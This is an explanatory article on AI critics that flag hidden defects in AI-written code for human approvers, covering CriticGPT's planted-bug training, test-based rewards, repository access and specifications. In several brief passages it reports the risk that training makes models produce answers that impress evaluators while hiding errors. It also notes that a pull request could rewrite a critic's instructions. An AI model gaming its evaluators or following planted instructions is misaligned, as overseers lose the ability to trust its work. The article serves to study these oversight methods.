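# AI critics that point out hidden defects before a human approves AI-written work

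## What human approval misses and what an AI critic adds

An AI critic is an AI model, or a system around one, that reads a piece of work and lists the problems it finds for the person who has to accept or reject the work. The work is usually computer code, now often written by another AI model, called the generator. Each item on the critic's list, called a finding, describes one problem. The person decides whether the problem is real and serious enough to hold the work back.

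People approve AI-written code in two rather different settings, and developers have put critics into both.

Code review is a familiar form of human approval. A programmer who wants to change a program normally doesn't edit the main copy. She prepares the change separately and submits it as a pull request, a page that shows which lines would be removed and what would replace them, and where people can comment. A reviewer, usually a colleague, reads it, may ask for corrections, and then accepts it, and the change merges into the main code. This is meant to be a careful inspection, but Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) note from earlier research, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, that reviews tend to be brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals.

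The other setting is inside the companies that build AI models, where the approver is a rater paid to score a model's answers. Companies use these scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same request, and raters compare them. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Nobody has to define a good answer, because raters only have to recognise one.

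According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and raters have more trouble spotting them. A reviewer who misses a bug lets in that one bug, but a rater who misses one also teaches the reward model to score similar code highly, and training then pushes the generator to write more of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that when people check carelessly, training could favour answers that impress the evaluator but contain systematic errors that the evaluator tends to miss.

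*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how much raters miss. It re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of them not code. When a critic claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critic's comment, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% had their rating substantially lowered. The two groups differ somewhat, since the 24% comes from answers the critic had flagged, but the gap is wide.

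### Defects that do not show at approval

Both kinds of approver can see whether the code is neat, whether it seems to answer the request, and perhaps whether it runs. A latent defect is already present at that point but causes problems only later, or rarely, or for someone else. Code can contain many such defects, and critics look for three kinds.

A functional bug makes the program do the wrong thing. The line `average = total / len(orders)` works on any day with orders but crashes the program on a day with none. An approver who tests it on last week's data will see nothing wrong if every day that week had orders.

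A security flaw lets somebody make a program do what its owner meant to forbid. McAleese and colleagues show one that ChatGPT wrote when asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. The answer relied on the check `if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir)`. This gives the right result for ordinary files inside the folder or far outside it. But the path of a neighbouring folder such as `/safedir_private` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function opens files there too. This harms the people whose files leak, who had no part in the review.

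A maintainability problem makes the code harder to understand or change but doesn't affect the program's behaviour. If a pull request adds `total = net * 1.19` to nine files, all nine will give the right total until the tax rate changes and someone who never saw that pull request updates only eight of them.

The categories overlap a little, since a security flaw is also a case of a program doing the wrong thing, but practitioners use much the same division. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* has the model look for problems of correctness, performance, security and maintainability.

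Automated tests are the usual safeguard against code that only looks right, since they run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. They help with functional bugs but much less with maintainability problems, where there is no wrong behaviour to catch. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark of AI edits to existing code, distinguishes edits that break the program from edits that compile and pass every hidden functional test but violate the maintainability requirement the task was built around. On a number of its tasks, many AI coding tools produced the second kind.

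*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) summarizes older experiments, including two that compared pairs of systems that did the same thing but differed in how well they were structured. In one, adding new functions to the worse-structured system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, changes in requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer.

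To learn what code reviewers find, Mäntylä sat in on nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering-design software, took notes, recorded the discussion, and labelled every issue the team raised. The study sorted the issues into functional defects, which may make the system fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand, modify or extend, or less compliant with standards. Evolvability is close to what most people now call maintainability. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the issues concerned evolvability and 23% concerned function. In 23 reviews by students, the evolvability share was 85%. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes from the reviews of two open-source projects and found a split of about 75 to 25, so the finding is not limited to one company.

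However, the developers had tested their code before the review, and that testing had presumably removed some functional bugs. The review team counted anything they agreed was a departure from quality as a defect, and about a tenth of the evolvability defects concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. The percentages are also shares of the defects reviewers found. Nobody knows how many defects went unnoticed, so the 23% is little help in estimating how many functional bugs, let alone security flaws, reviewers miss.

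AI critics seem to focus on function, unlike human reviewers, who tend to focus on evolvability. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined the comments that CodeRabbit, a commercial critic, left on pull requests, and found that 75.9% concerned function and 24.1% evolvability. The functional share was growing by about 0.7% a month. A critic and a human reviewer could therefore work well together, since each covers what the other tends to leave, but this works less well if the human stops commenting.

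### Where a critic stands and how to score it

A critic can help a rater. McAleese and colleagues filled in the contractors' answer form with the critic's comments beforehand, and the contractors kept, deleted or reworded them and sometimes added their own. A critic can also help a code reviewer by posting its findings on the pull request, where a colleague's comments would go. Anthropic's Code Review works this way and, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, does not approve pull requests, which "is still a human call". Finally, a critic can act as an automatic gate, so that a change it passes merges without anyone reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that began to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval in early 2026.

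The effect of a critic's mistake depends on where the critic is used. If it misses a bug while helping a rater, and the rater misses it too, the error becomes a training signal. If the same happens with a reviewer, the result is one bug in one program. When the critic acts as a gate, no human decides whether to approve the work, so every defect it misses gets through. False alarms also do harm: OpenAI concedes that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic made up, while a reviewer mostly loses time and patience.

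Two numbers describe how a critic does. Precision is the share of its findings that are real problems, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. Suppose a pull request contains 12 defects, and the critic reports 10 findings, of which 6 are real:

precision = 6 / 10 = 60%

recall = 6 / 12 = 50%

The other 4 findings are false alarms, and 6 defects remain for the reviewer to catch unaided. If the critic writes more freely, it might report 20 findings and hit 9 of the 12 defects, which would raise recall to 75% and lower precision to 45%. McAleese and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug in question, but also more likely to include something spurious. They could not say which balance is best for RLHF, because finding out would require running the whole data collection separately for each setting.

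A true but trivial finding still counts toward precision, so a critic that reported only misspelled comments could score 100%. Computing recall requires knowing how many defects there are, and in ordinary code nobody does. Researchers get around this by planting bugs themselves, but then they have to argue that planted bugs resemble natural ones.

Neither number measures how many defects the critic finds that a human reviewer would miss, either. Suppose the reviewer would have found 4 of the 12 defects alone. If the critic's 6 include all 4, the two together find 6. If they include none of the 4, the two together find 10. A critic with modest recall can therefore be more useful than one with higher recall if it finds more of the defects that people miss.

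### Code output and review capacity

Software researchers were building automatic reviewers before large language models, but work on critics that help people judge AI output began with Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022. They trained models to criticise summaries of short texts by imitating human-written critiques, and people who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained largely on planted bugs to comment on ChatGPT's code for raters. Companies then began using critics on ordinary pull requests. Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that OpenAI's critic was reviewing every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026, after running it on nearly all of its own pull requests.

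The companies give much the same reason for doing this, which is that people can no longer read everything. In the written account accompanying the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year. These companies have a product to sell, so it helps that He and colleagues, all academics and none employed by the company they studied, measured the pressure on reviewers from that company's own records.

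The firm is mid-sized and sells business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, using AI coding tools with no spending cap. He and colleagues had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

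Over the same stretch the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. This is what happened to review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
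| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (21% of 3.1 times the volume), if the shares and the volume count from roughly the same starting point. But the number of pull requests with no written human comment about quadrupled. The median reviewer kept commenting on around three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

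He and colleagues regard this as a near-best case for AI adoption, so other firms may see less of both the speed and the strain. Duma and colleagues looked at 33,596 AI-written pull requests in open-source projects on GitHub and found that 61% received no review. Of the reviewed ones, 59% had only AI reviews and 10% had only human reviews. The 61% may mislead because it includes projects that review very little of anything. Within projects that had both kinds of pull request, the human-written ones went unreviewed slightly more often than the AI-written ones (35% against 29%). The clearer difference was in who did the reviewing: people alone handled 25% of the reviewed human-written pull requests and 8% of the reviewed AI-written ones.

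Reviewers were also approving work without comment before AI-written code became common. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier studies that found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and little more than "looks good to me" on 18%. An AI critic can supply some of the missing comments. Anthropic says the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% once Code Review was running, though that figure doesn't show how many defects were fixed.

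Crude measures showed little change in quality at the firm He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that merged barely changed, and neither did the share that existed only to undo an earlier change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but claim nothing more, because these measures miss many defects and don't measure maintainability. They also checked whether people who submitted AI-written pull requests had to follow up with a bug fix within 14 days, but that window can miss problems like a tax rate pasted into nine files, which can remain there for years.

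## Training a critic on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 critics to imitate human critiques. OpenAI instead trained CriticGPT with RLHF and had people rank critiques rather than answers.

But a person can only rank critiques well if she knows what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues expected several problems with using ordinary ChatGPT answers. Style might sway the contractors ranking the critiques, who might also be unable to check an obscure claim or might miss a serious bug that every critique left out. These are much the same weaknesses that made a critic desirable. Many answers would also contain no serious bug, and ranking critiques of those teaches a critic very little. So OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into the code.

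### From a planted bug to a reward

A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited it to introduce a subtle bug, and wrote an explanation as if they had just caught that bug in code review. For example, if the code adds up all orders placed between two dates using the condition `start <= order.date <= end`, the contractor could change the second `<=` to `<`. The function would still run and most totals would look plausible, but it would leave out every order from the last day. The contractor would then write a sentence explaining that these orders are missing.

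The bug also had to be difficult for an AI. Contractors had access to a critic, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts (a model's output varies from run to run). If a critic catches a bug every time, its critiques can't be ranked by whether they caught it. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both researchers and critics. OpenAI also twice replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one, so much of the data contains bugs that ChatGPT tended to miss, and much of it contains bugs that an early CriticGPT tended to miss.

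The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth came from the contractor's own explanation. For each critique the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick, meaning a complaint that is true but too minor to matter?
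- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

Contractors usually rated their own critiques more generously than an independent rater did, though they sometimes admitted that a model had done better.

From these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model for critiques, adding as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the compute budget allowed.

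The last training step changes the critic itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. The critic writes a critique, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring critiques a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each change so that one odd score can't throw the model off course. This repeats many times without contractors, because the reward model stands in for them. (When the finished critic runs, a search over many draft critiques lets OpenAI trade length against false alarms.)

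CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, and CriticGPT's further training used less computing power than ChatGPT's. Any advantage CriticGPT has over ChatGPT is therefore hard to attribute to a stronger starting point.

### Why a known bug helps

A reward model can only learn preferences that people share. If one contractor ranks critique A above critique B and another does the reverse, the comparison is mostly noise. McAleese and colleagues found that pairs of contractors agreed much more on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for low-rated answers taken straight from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it.

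The order-totalling function shows why. One critique might point out that the function leaves out orders from the last day. Another might miss this but be longer and more confident, recommending better variable names and warning of a crash on an empty list that would not happen. A contractor who planted the bug would prefer the first critique, but one who didn't know about the changed `<=` could easily prefer the second.

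To test whether planting bugs helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 did the judging, following the contractors' procedure, and the researchers give no figures because they thought the result too poor to justify human evaluation. They suspect that lower agreement between contractors led to a worse reward model. That seems likely, but unaltered code also contains fewer serious bugs to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

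Another risk of planting bugs was that the people inserting them might leave some stylistic trace, which a critic could learn to spot without understanding the code. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests there was no easy giveaway.

### What CriticGPT achieved in 2024

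McAleese and colleagues had contractors write critiques as a human baseline. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes per answer, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

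The contractors did badly mainly because they made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge the task needed, such as how a particular Python library behaves, and some of the bugs were hard to find. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could beat the models, and limit their claim to experienced contractors of the sort who supply ChatGPT's training data. The filter on planted bugs probably put the critics at a disadvantage, if anything, because contractors had chosen bugs that a critic sometimes missed. On the other hand, CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same kind.

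The second test used natural bugs, from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 63% as well, where 50% would mean no difference. These figures are poor evidence about latent defects, because a person had already caught every bug in this set, which leaves out the bugs that people miss. The bugs were also easier and less severe than the planted ones. The result on answers that raters had called flawless is better evidence about latent defects.

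Another way to catch more bugs is to build a bigger model. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and found that larger ones missed fewer planted bugs, with or without critic training. By extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT, they estimated that matching CriticGPT without critic training would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computing power used in the first, general stage of training). They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the type that suited CriticGPT best.

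CriticGPT's advantage was less clear on natural bugs. Without the search procedure, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had a larger training budget. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a ChatGPT trained on a similar budget, but it had also become more cautious and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. So the choice of bugs to plant also affects what a critic learns to ignore. If contractors seldom plant bugs that occur when two users save at once, for example, training gives the critic little reason to mention them.

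### The limits of the method

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that this was far from real software work. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or word fragments, which is perhaps a few dozen lines of code. Each was a single snippet, with no other files to consult. OpenAI adds that the work focused on errors that a comment can point out in one place. The faulty `startswith` check is such an error because the whole problem is on one line, but the tax rate pasted into nine files is not, because each copy looks fine by itself.

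They also concede that planted bugs are quite different from the errors a model makes by itself, and suggest training models to plant bugs, which might produce more natural ones. They assumed, without testing it, that if raters catch more bugs, the generator trained on their ratings will write better code. But a critic that keeps making the same mistake could introduce a new bias into those ratings. Testing the assumption would have meant running ChatGPT's training with and without the critic, which cost too much.

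CriticGPT's bug-planting method has held up better than its scores, which come from a GPT-4 model in 2024. In December 2025, Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues wrote that the earlier research had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

Training can improve a model's critiques without getting it to mention every flaw it could detect. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this, because detecting a flaw doesn't help a person unless the critic points it out.

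They trained a single model to do several tasks, so that a difference between tasks couldn't come from one model being more capable than another. In one task the model answered yes or no to whether a summary contained a flaw. The probability that it gave to "yes" served as a flaw score. In another it wrote a critique naming a flaw. These outputs are hard to compare directly, so the researchers turned both into ways of choosing between two answers to the same question:

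1. Choosing by score: keep the answer with the lower flaw score.
2. Choosing by critique: have the model critique both answers, have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keep the answer with the less serious valid critique.

They then compared the quality of the answers that each method kept. If choosing by score gives better answers, the model's yes-or-no judgments contain information that its critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues call the difference the critique-discrimination gap. In one of their examples, a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom but leaves out that the kingdom is in a video game. A model with a large gap might give this summary a high flaw score but critique something less important.

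The gap was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model had to find true and false values that satisfy a formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions, where choosing by critique did better. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but across all the tasks there was no clear sign that critiques were catching up.

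It is unclear how much of the gap is knowledge that better training could bring out. A flaw score can be right for reasons that wouldn't work as a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might give a summary a high score because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting any flaw in that summary. The gap could also be larger than it looks, because people throw out invalid critiques, which improves the choice by critique but not the score.

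When McAleese and colleagues revisited the question with code, they found that a classifier's yes-or-no judgments were an unreliable yardstick for critiques. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether someone had altered the code, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques can evidently find bugs that a classifier misses, and the researchers left this gap to future work.

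### Test results in place of rankings

OpenAI planted bugs because it wanted a method for open-ended work, where no automatic check can tell whether an answer is right. Much code can be checked automatically, because developers write tests for it. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers dropped the contractors, ran the tests instead, and rewarded the critic when its verdict matched the result. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

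*SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic for coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps. The critic reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent succeeded. It gets a reward of +1 if its judgment agrees with the tests and −1 if it doesn't. For 91.3% of the data, it had only test results to learn from, with no written reasoning to imitate. *Critique-Coder* (2025) instead aims to produce a model that writes better code. It mixes two kinds of exercise for the same model. In one, the model judges a given solution and gets a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. In the other, it writes a solution and gets a reward equal to the share of tests that the solution passes.

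In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied which parts of this recipe matter. They collected 4,903 competitive-programming problems, had eight models write solutions, and ran every solution. They made lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick it. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time. The largest model picked correctly in 88% of new lists like the ones it had trained on, and in 84% when stronger models had written the programs.

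The researchers removed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| Without long written reasoning before the verdict | 35% | 50% | 54% |
| Without learning from the model's own current attempts | 21% | 56% | 74% |
| Without learning from wrong verdicts | 32% | 53% | 67% |

*Average share of lists in which the model picked the correct program, across the four test sets of Venkatkrishna and colleagues.*

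Learning from the model's own attempts mattered most for the smallest model, and long reasoning mattered most for the largest, though the version without long reasoning also had a lower output limit. At 14 billion parameters, training on a fixed set of earlier attempts cost about a fifth as much per step and lost only 7 points, so it could be the sensible choice for a team with a small budget.

One of their test sets is relevant to hidden defects because its wrong programs were nearly right, passing 70% to 90% of the tests. On this set, the largest model's accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. The wrong programs in its training data had all failed at least half of their tests, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend training on harder mixtures.

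A deeper weakness of using tests as the reward is that it can discourage a critic from reporting the defects that tests miss. Tests for the `/safedir` function would probably check that it opens a file inside the folder and refuses one far away. The faulty function passes both, so a critic that correctly calls it unsafe would lose reward. This training can still teach a critic to predict test results, which is useful when running tests is slow or expensive. A person can plant any bug they think of, without needing a test that catches it.

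### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

A correct verdict doesn't tell the person approving the work where the problem is, so a model could do very well in *Aletheia* and still have the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured. Some later methods reward what the critic writes.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critique if it leads to working code. A generator writes a solution, the critic comments on it, the generator revises it, and the critic gets a reward if the revision passes the tests. The generator itself never changes. Training has two stages:

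1. The critic sees the test results while it writes critiques. The researchers then remove the results from the input and train the critic to write the same critiques without them.
2. The critic writes a group of critiques of the same solution, and training favours those whose revisions succeed more often than the group's average. If all the revisions succeed, or all of them fail, that solution teaches nothing.

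The generator, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.9% of a set of hard contest problems on the first try. It solved 8.4% after one round of criticism from the same model, not yet trained as a critic. The first stage of training did not improve on that, because the critic's feedback kept leading the generator to abandon correct solutions. After the second stage, the generator solved 11.8%, the same as with an untrained critic that could read the test results, so the trained critic had apparently learned to infer some of what the tests would have shown. Three rounds with the trained critic raised the figure to 15.2%.

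But the reader of these critiques is another model. If a critique contains one false alarm and one useful hint, and the revised code passes, it earns the full reward. A human reviewer would find that critique less useful, because they would have to check both claims. Xie and colleagues don't test whether their critiques help people, and rewarding only the final code doesn't directly train the critic to be readable or honest about uncertainty.

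Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a generator and a critic together on the same test runs. Besides predicting pass or fail, the critic learns to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing import, which the test run reveals. The critic's score also feeds into the generator's training, but only as far as it has proved right. For each problem the generator writes eight programs, and the signal for each program is

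A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is how well the program did on the tests compared with the other seven, S is how highly the critic scored it compared with the others, and ρ is how closely the critic's ranking of all eight matches the test results. When ρ is 0.8, S is multiplied by 0.4, and when ρ is 0, the critic's score has no effect. On six programming benchmarks, the generator solved an average of 48.3% of problems, compared with 44.9% for one that learned from tests alone. Naming a failure type gives a person more information than a verdict alone, but much less than the contractors' explanations of planted bugs.

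### Training a critic for pull requests

OpenAI trained the critic in its Codex coding product specifically to review code, as part of two models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe the training data or the reward, so it's unclear whether planted bugs played any part. They say they trained the critic to reason at length, use tools, work across a whole codebase, and meet targets for precision and speed. When people judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, they found fewer wrong or unimportant ones from this critic than from a general GPT-5 model that saw only the changed lines.

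OpenAI also explains why the checker that scores a generator during training makes a bad critic for reviewers. A false alarm does little harm during training, so the checker can be over-sensitive in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. It may also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted. A critic on a real pull request often has to work from an incomplete specification, and its false alarms take up people's time. If the same model did both jobs, the generator might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to score well, which would make the reviews worse too. OpenAI therefore trains the critic for reviewers as a separate task, and monitors how well it grades Codex's own code.

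## Giving the critic requirements, code access and time

The quality of a critic's reviews depends on its setup as well as its training. Whoever installs it decides how much code it can read, whether it is told what the change should do, whether it can run code, and how much computing it can use on each review. Most of these extras take time or money, and some can make the reviews worse.

### The change alone or the whole repository

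The simplest setup gives the critic only the diff, the list of lines that a pull request removes and adds. By default, a diff includes three unchanged lines on either side of an edit. *LAURA* (2025) tries to overcome this limit by adding the surrounding code. Sometimes the diff is enough, as with the faulty `startswith` check, which fits on one line. But if a later pull request changes the tax rate in only eight of the nine files that contain it, the diff shows eight correct edits and omits the ninth file.

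Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AACR-Bench* how often review comments require more than the diff. They collected 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests from popular open-source projects, and experienced engineers checked the comments and marked how much context each one required. Half needed only the diff, about a third needed the rest of the same file, and about 15% needed other files or the pull request's description.

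At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone, though reviews were fastest with only the diff. Because the model got both abilities together, the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped. In the accompanying talk, Trębacz says some context will always be missing, such as the developer's intentions and often the full environment the software runs in.

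Academic results are less encouraging. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests and scored them against the problems that human reviewers had raised. Given the diff and a short summary of it, no model found more than 31% of the problems. All eight scored worse when Kumar added code from around the change, and he advises teams to show critics only the diff. But his prompts never exceeded about 2,500 tokens, perhaps 250 lines of code, and the median pull request in the collection added 158 lines across six files. The prompts therefore had room only for fragments of the surrounding code, which a program had picked in advance. These results are a good reason not to pad a prompt, but they provide little evidence about a critic that can look things up for itself.

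Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches with five models. Adding the three most similar pieces of code from the repository changed precision by less than a point and recall by about three points at most. (The paper reports larger swings for one kind of retrieval, but its main table seems to list those rows against the wrong models, because their recall figures match the paper's second table only if the rows are assigned to different models.)

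Running the same models inside Claude Code, an agent that chooses which files to read, made a much bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. GPT-5.2 gained only three points of precision, and its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. Most of the agents did relatively better on problems that required reading other files, but even on those problems, each model found fewer as an agent than it did with the diff alone.

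The agents wrote far fewer comments, so the drop in recall may come partly from how readily each setup comments, and it doesn't necessarily mean that reading files makes a critic overlook things. The answer key could also favour setups that comment a lot, because about three quarters of its comments came from AI models, including the five under test.

A critic with access to the whole repository also needs a limit on what it reports, or it will comment on old problems unrelated to the change. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), critics could read every file but were told to report only issues that the pull request introduced or exposed. Access also creates a security risk, because a pull request could include edits to the critic's instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's Code Review takes its instructions from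 the main copy of the code and ignores any version in the pull request.

If an AI agent wrote the change, the critic can also get a record of how the agent worked, including the commands it ran and the approaches it abandoned. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) compared critics given only the repository and the change with critics also given this record. The record raised average recall from 23.0% to 25.9%, though recall fell slightly on code written by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain may have been small mainly because of how the critics used the record, since they opened only about a tenth of its text.

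### A specification to check against

Even the whole repository may not show what the code should do. For example, the function that adds up orders between two dates and leaves out the last day has a bug if the person who asked for it wanted that day included, but it is correct if they wanted the period to stop just before the end date.

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that a critic without a specification (a separate statement of what the program must do) can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but not whether it matches what the person wanted. When a request is vague, the generator fills the gaps with guesses, and a critic that learned from similar data will probably make the same ones. A critic from a different company might guess differently, but it still wouldn't have the missing requirement.

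Zietsman concludes that teams should first write requirements that a computer can run as tests. Those tests should decide whether the program behaves correctly, and AI critics should look for problems that are hard to express as tests, such as a design that is drifting away from what its authors intended.

One objection is that code carries many clues about its purpose, in its names, comments and the other code that calls it. Zietsman's own three experiments show how much those clues help. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Critics reviewed each function five times without a specification, and Zietsman also ran tests written to catch each bug.

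In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year error, and Claude caught all of them every time. Zietsman accepted that this didn't confirm the hypothesis and narrowed it to bugs that break a rule of a specialist field.

The second experiment used bugs of that kind. At first, descriptions inside the code stated the rules, so the critic could check the code against them. After Zietsman replaced those descriptions with neutral ones, Claude still caught three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use. Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and called the function correct.

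The third experiment used new functions and four critics. All four caught an electricity-billing bug in every run, but none caught a breach of a medical coding rule in any run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude described the swapped figures as the official ones in all five runs.

Zietsman's small experiments with planted bugs tested only one part of the argument, that critics without a specification can miss bugs that depend on outside rules. The perfect score of the written tests proves little, because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The experiments also had no planned comparison of the same critic with and without a specification, and the recommended division of work between tests and critics remains untested. Zietsman lists a controlled study with natural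 bugs among the open questions.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) offers some older evidence on the missing comparison. In it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether 492 AI-written solutions to short programming problems were correct. With the problem description, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 63.9%, and both did worse without it. Even with the description, though, the models were unreliable, and GPT-4o wrongly rejected 58% of reference solutions that passed every test.

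The prompt can add to this tendency. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied models that judge code against written requirements without running tests. They found that asking the models for explanations and fixes biased their verdicts. Zietsman summarises this as a bias towards calling correct code non-compliant.

Most pull requests don't come with a formal specification, but many have a description. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn that description into executable checks. It compares how the old and new versions of the code behave against those checks, refines the checks, and reviews its findings before reporting a likely bug. It found 12 bugs that OpenAI's Codex missed, with substantially higher precision. But the description may be wrong. If the model that wrote the code misunderstood the request and then wrote the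 description, the checks could treat the wrong behavior as correct. That is one reason to have a second model work out what the code does without seeing the requirements.

### Reading the code or running it

A critic that can run code can test what it does instead of working it out from reading alone. For the `/safedir` function, it could create a folder called `/safedir_private`, put a file in it, and call the function on that file. If the file opens, the critic has a test that a reviewer can repeat in seconds, which is much easier to judge than a paragraph of reasoning about path prefixes.

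To run code, the critic needs a working, isolated copy of the software and everything it depends on, which can be slow to set up for large programs. The results can also be misleading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a critic that runs the software before and after a change and compares the two. It warns about flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A critic that runs a flaky test once could report a bug that isn't there or miss one that is, so the proposal calls for repeated runs.

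OpenAI trained its critic to run code, whereas Anthropic's Code Review reads the code without building or running it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic's system has several agents read the change in parallel, then checks their candidate findings against the code. OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle which approach is better, because its critic gained repository access at the same time as the ability to run code.

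### Hints from static analysis

Static analysers are conventional programs that look for known kinds of mistake in code without running it. They apply their rules consistently, unlike language models, but they find only what their rules cover and raise many false alarms. Giving their results to a critic could combine the strengths of both.

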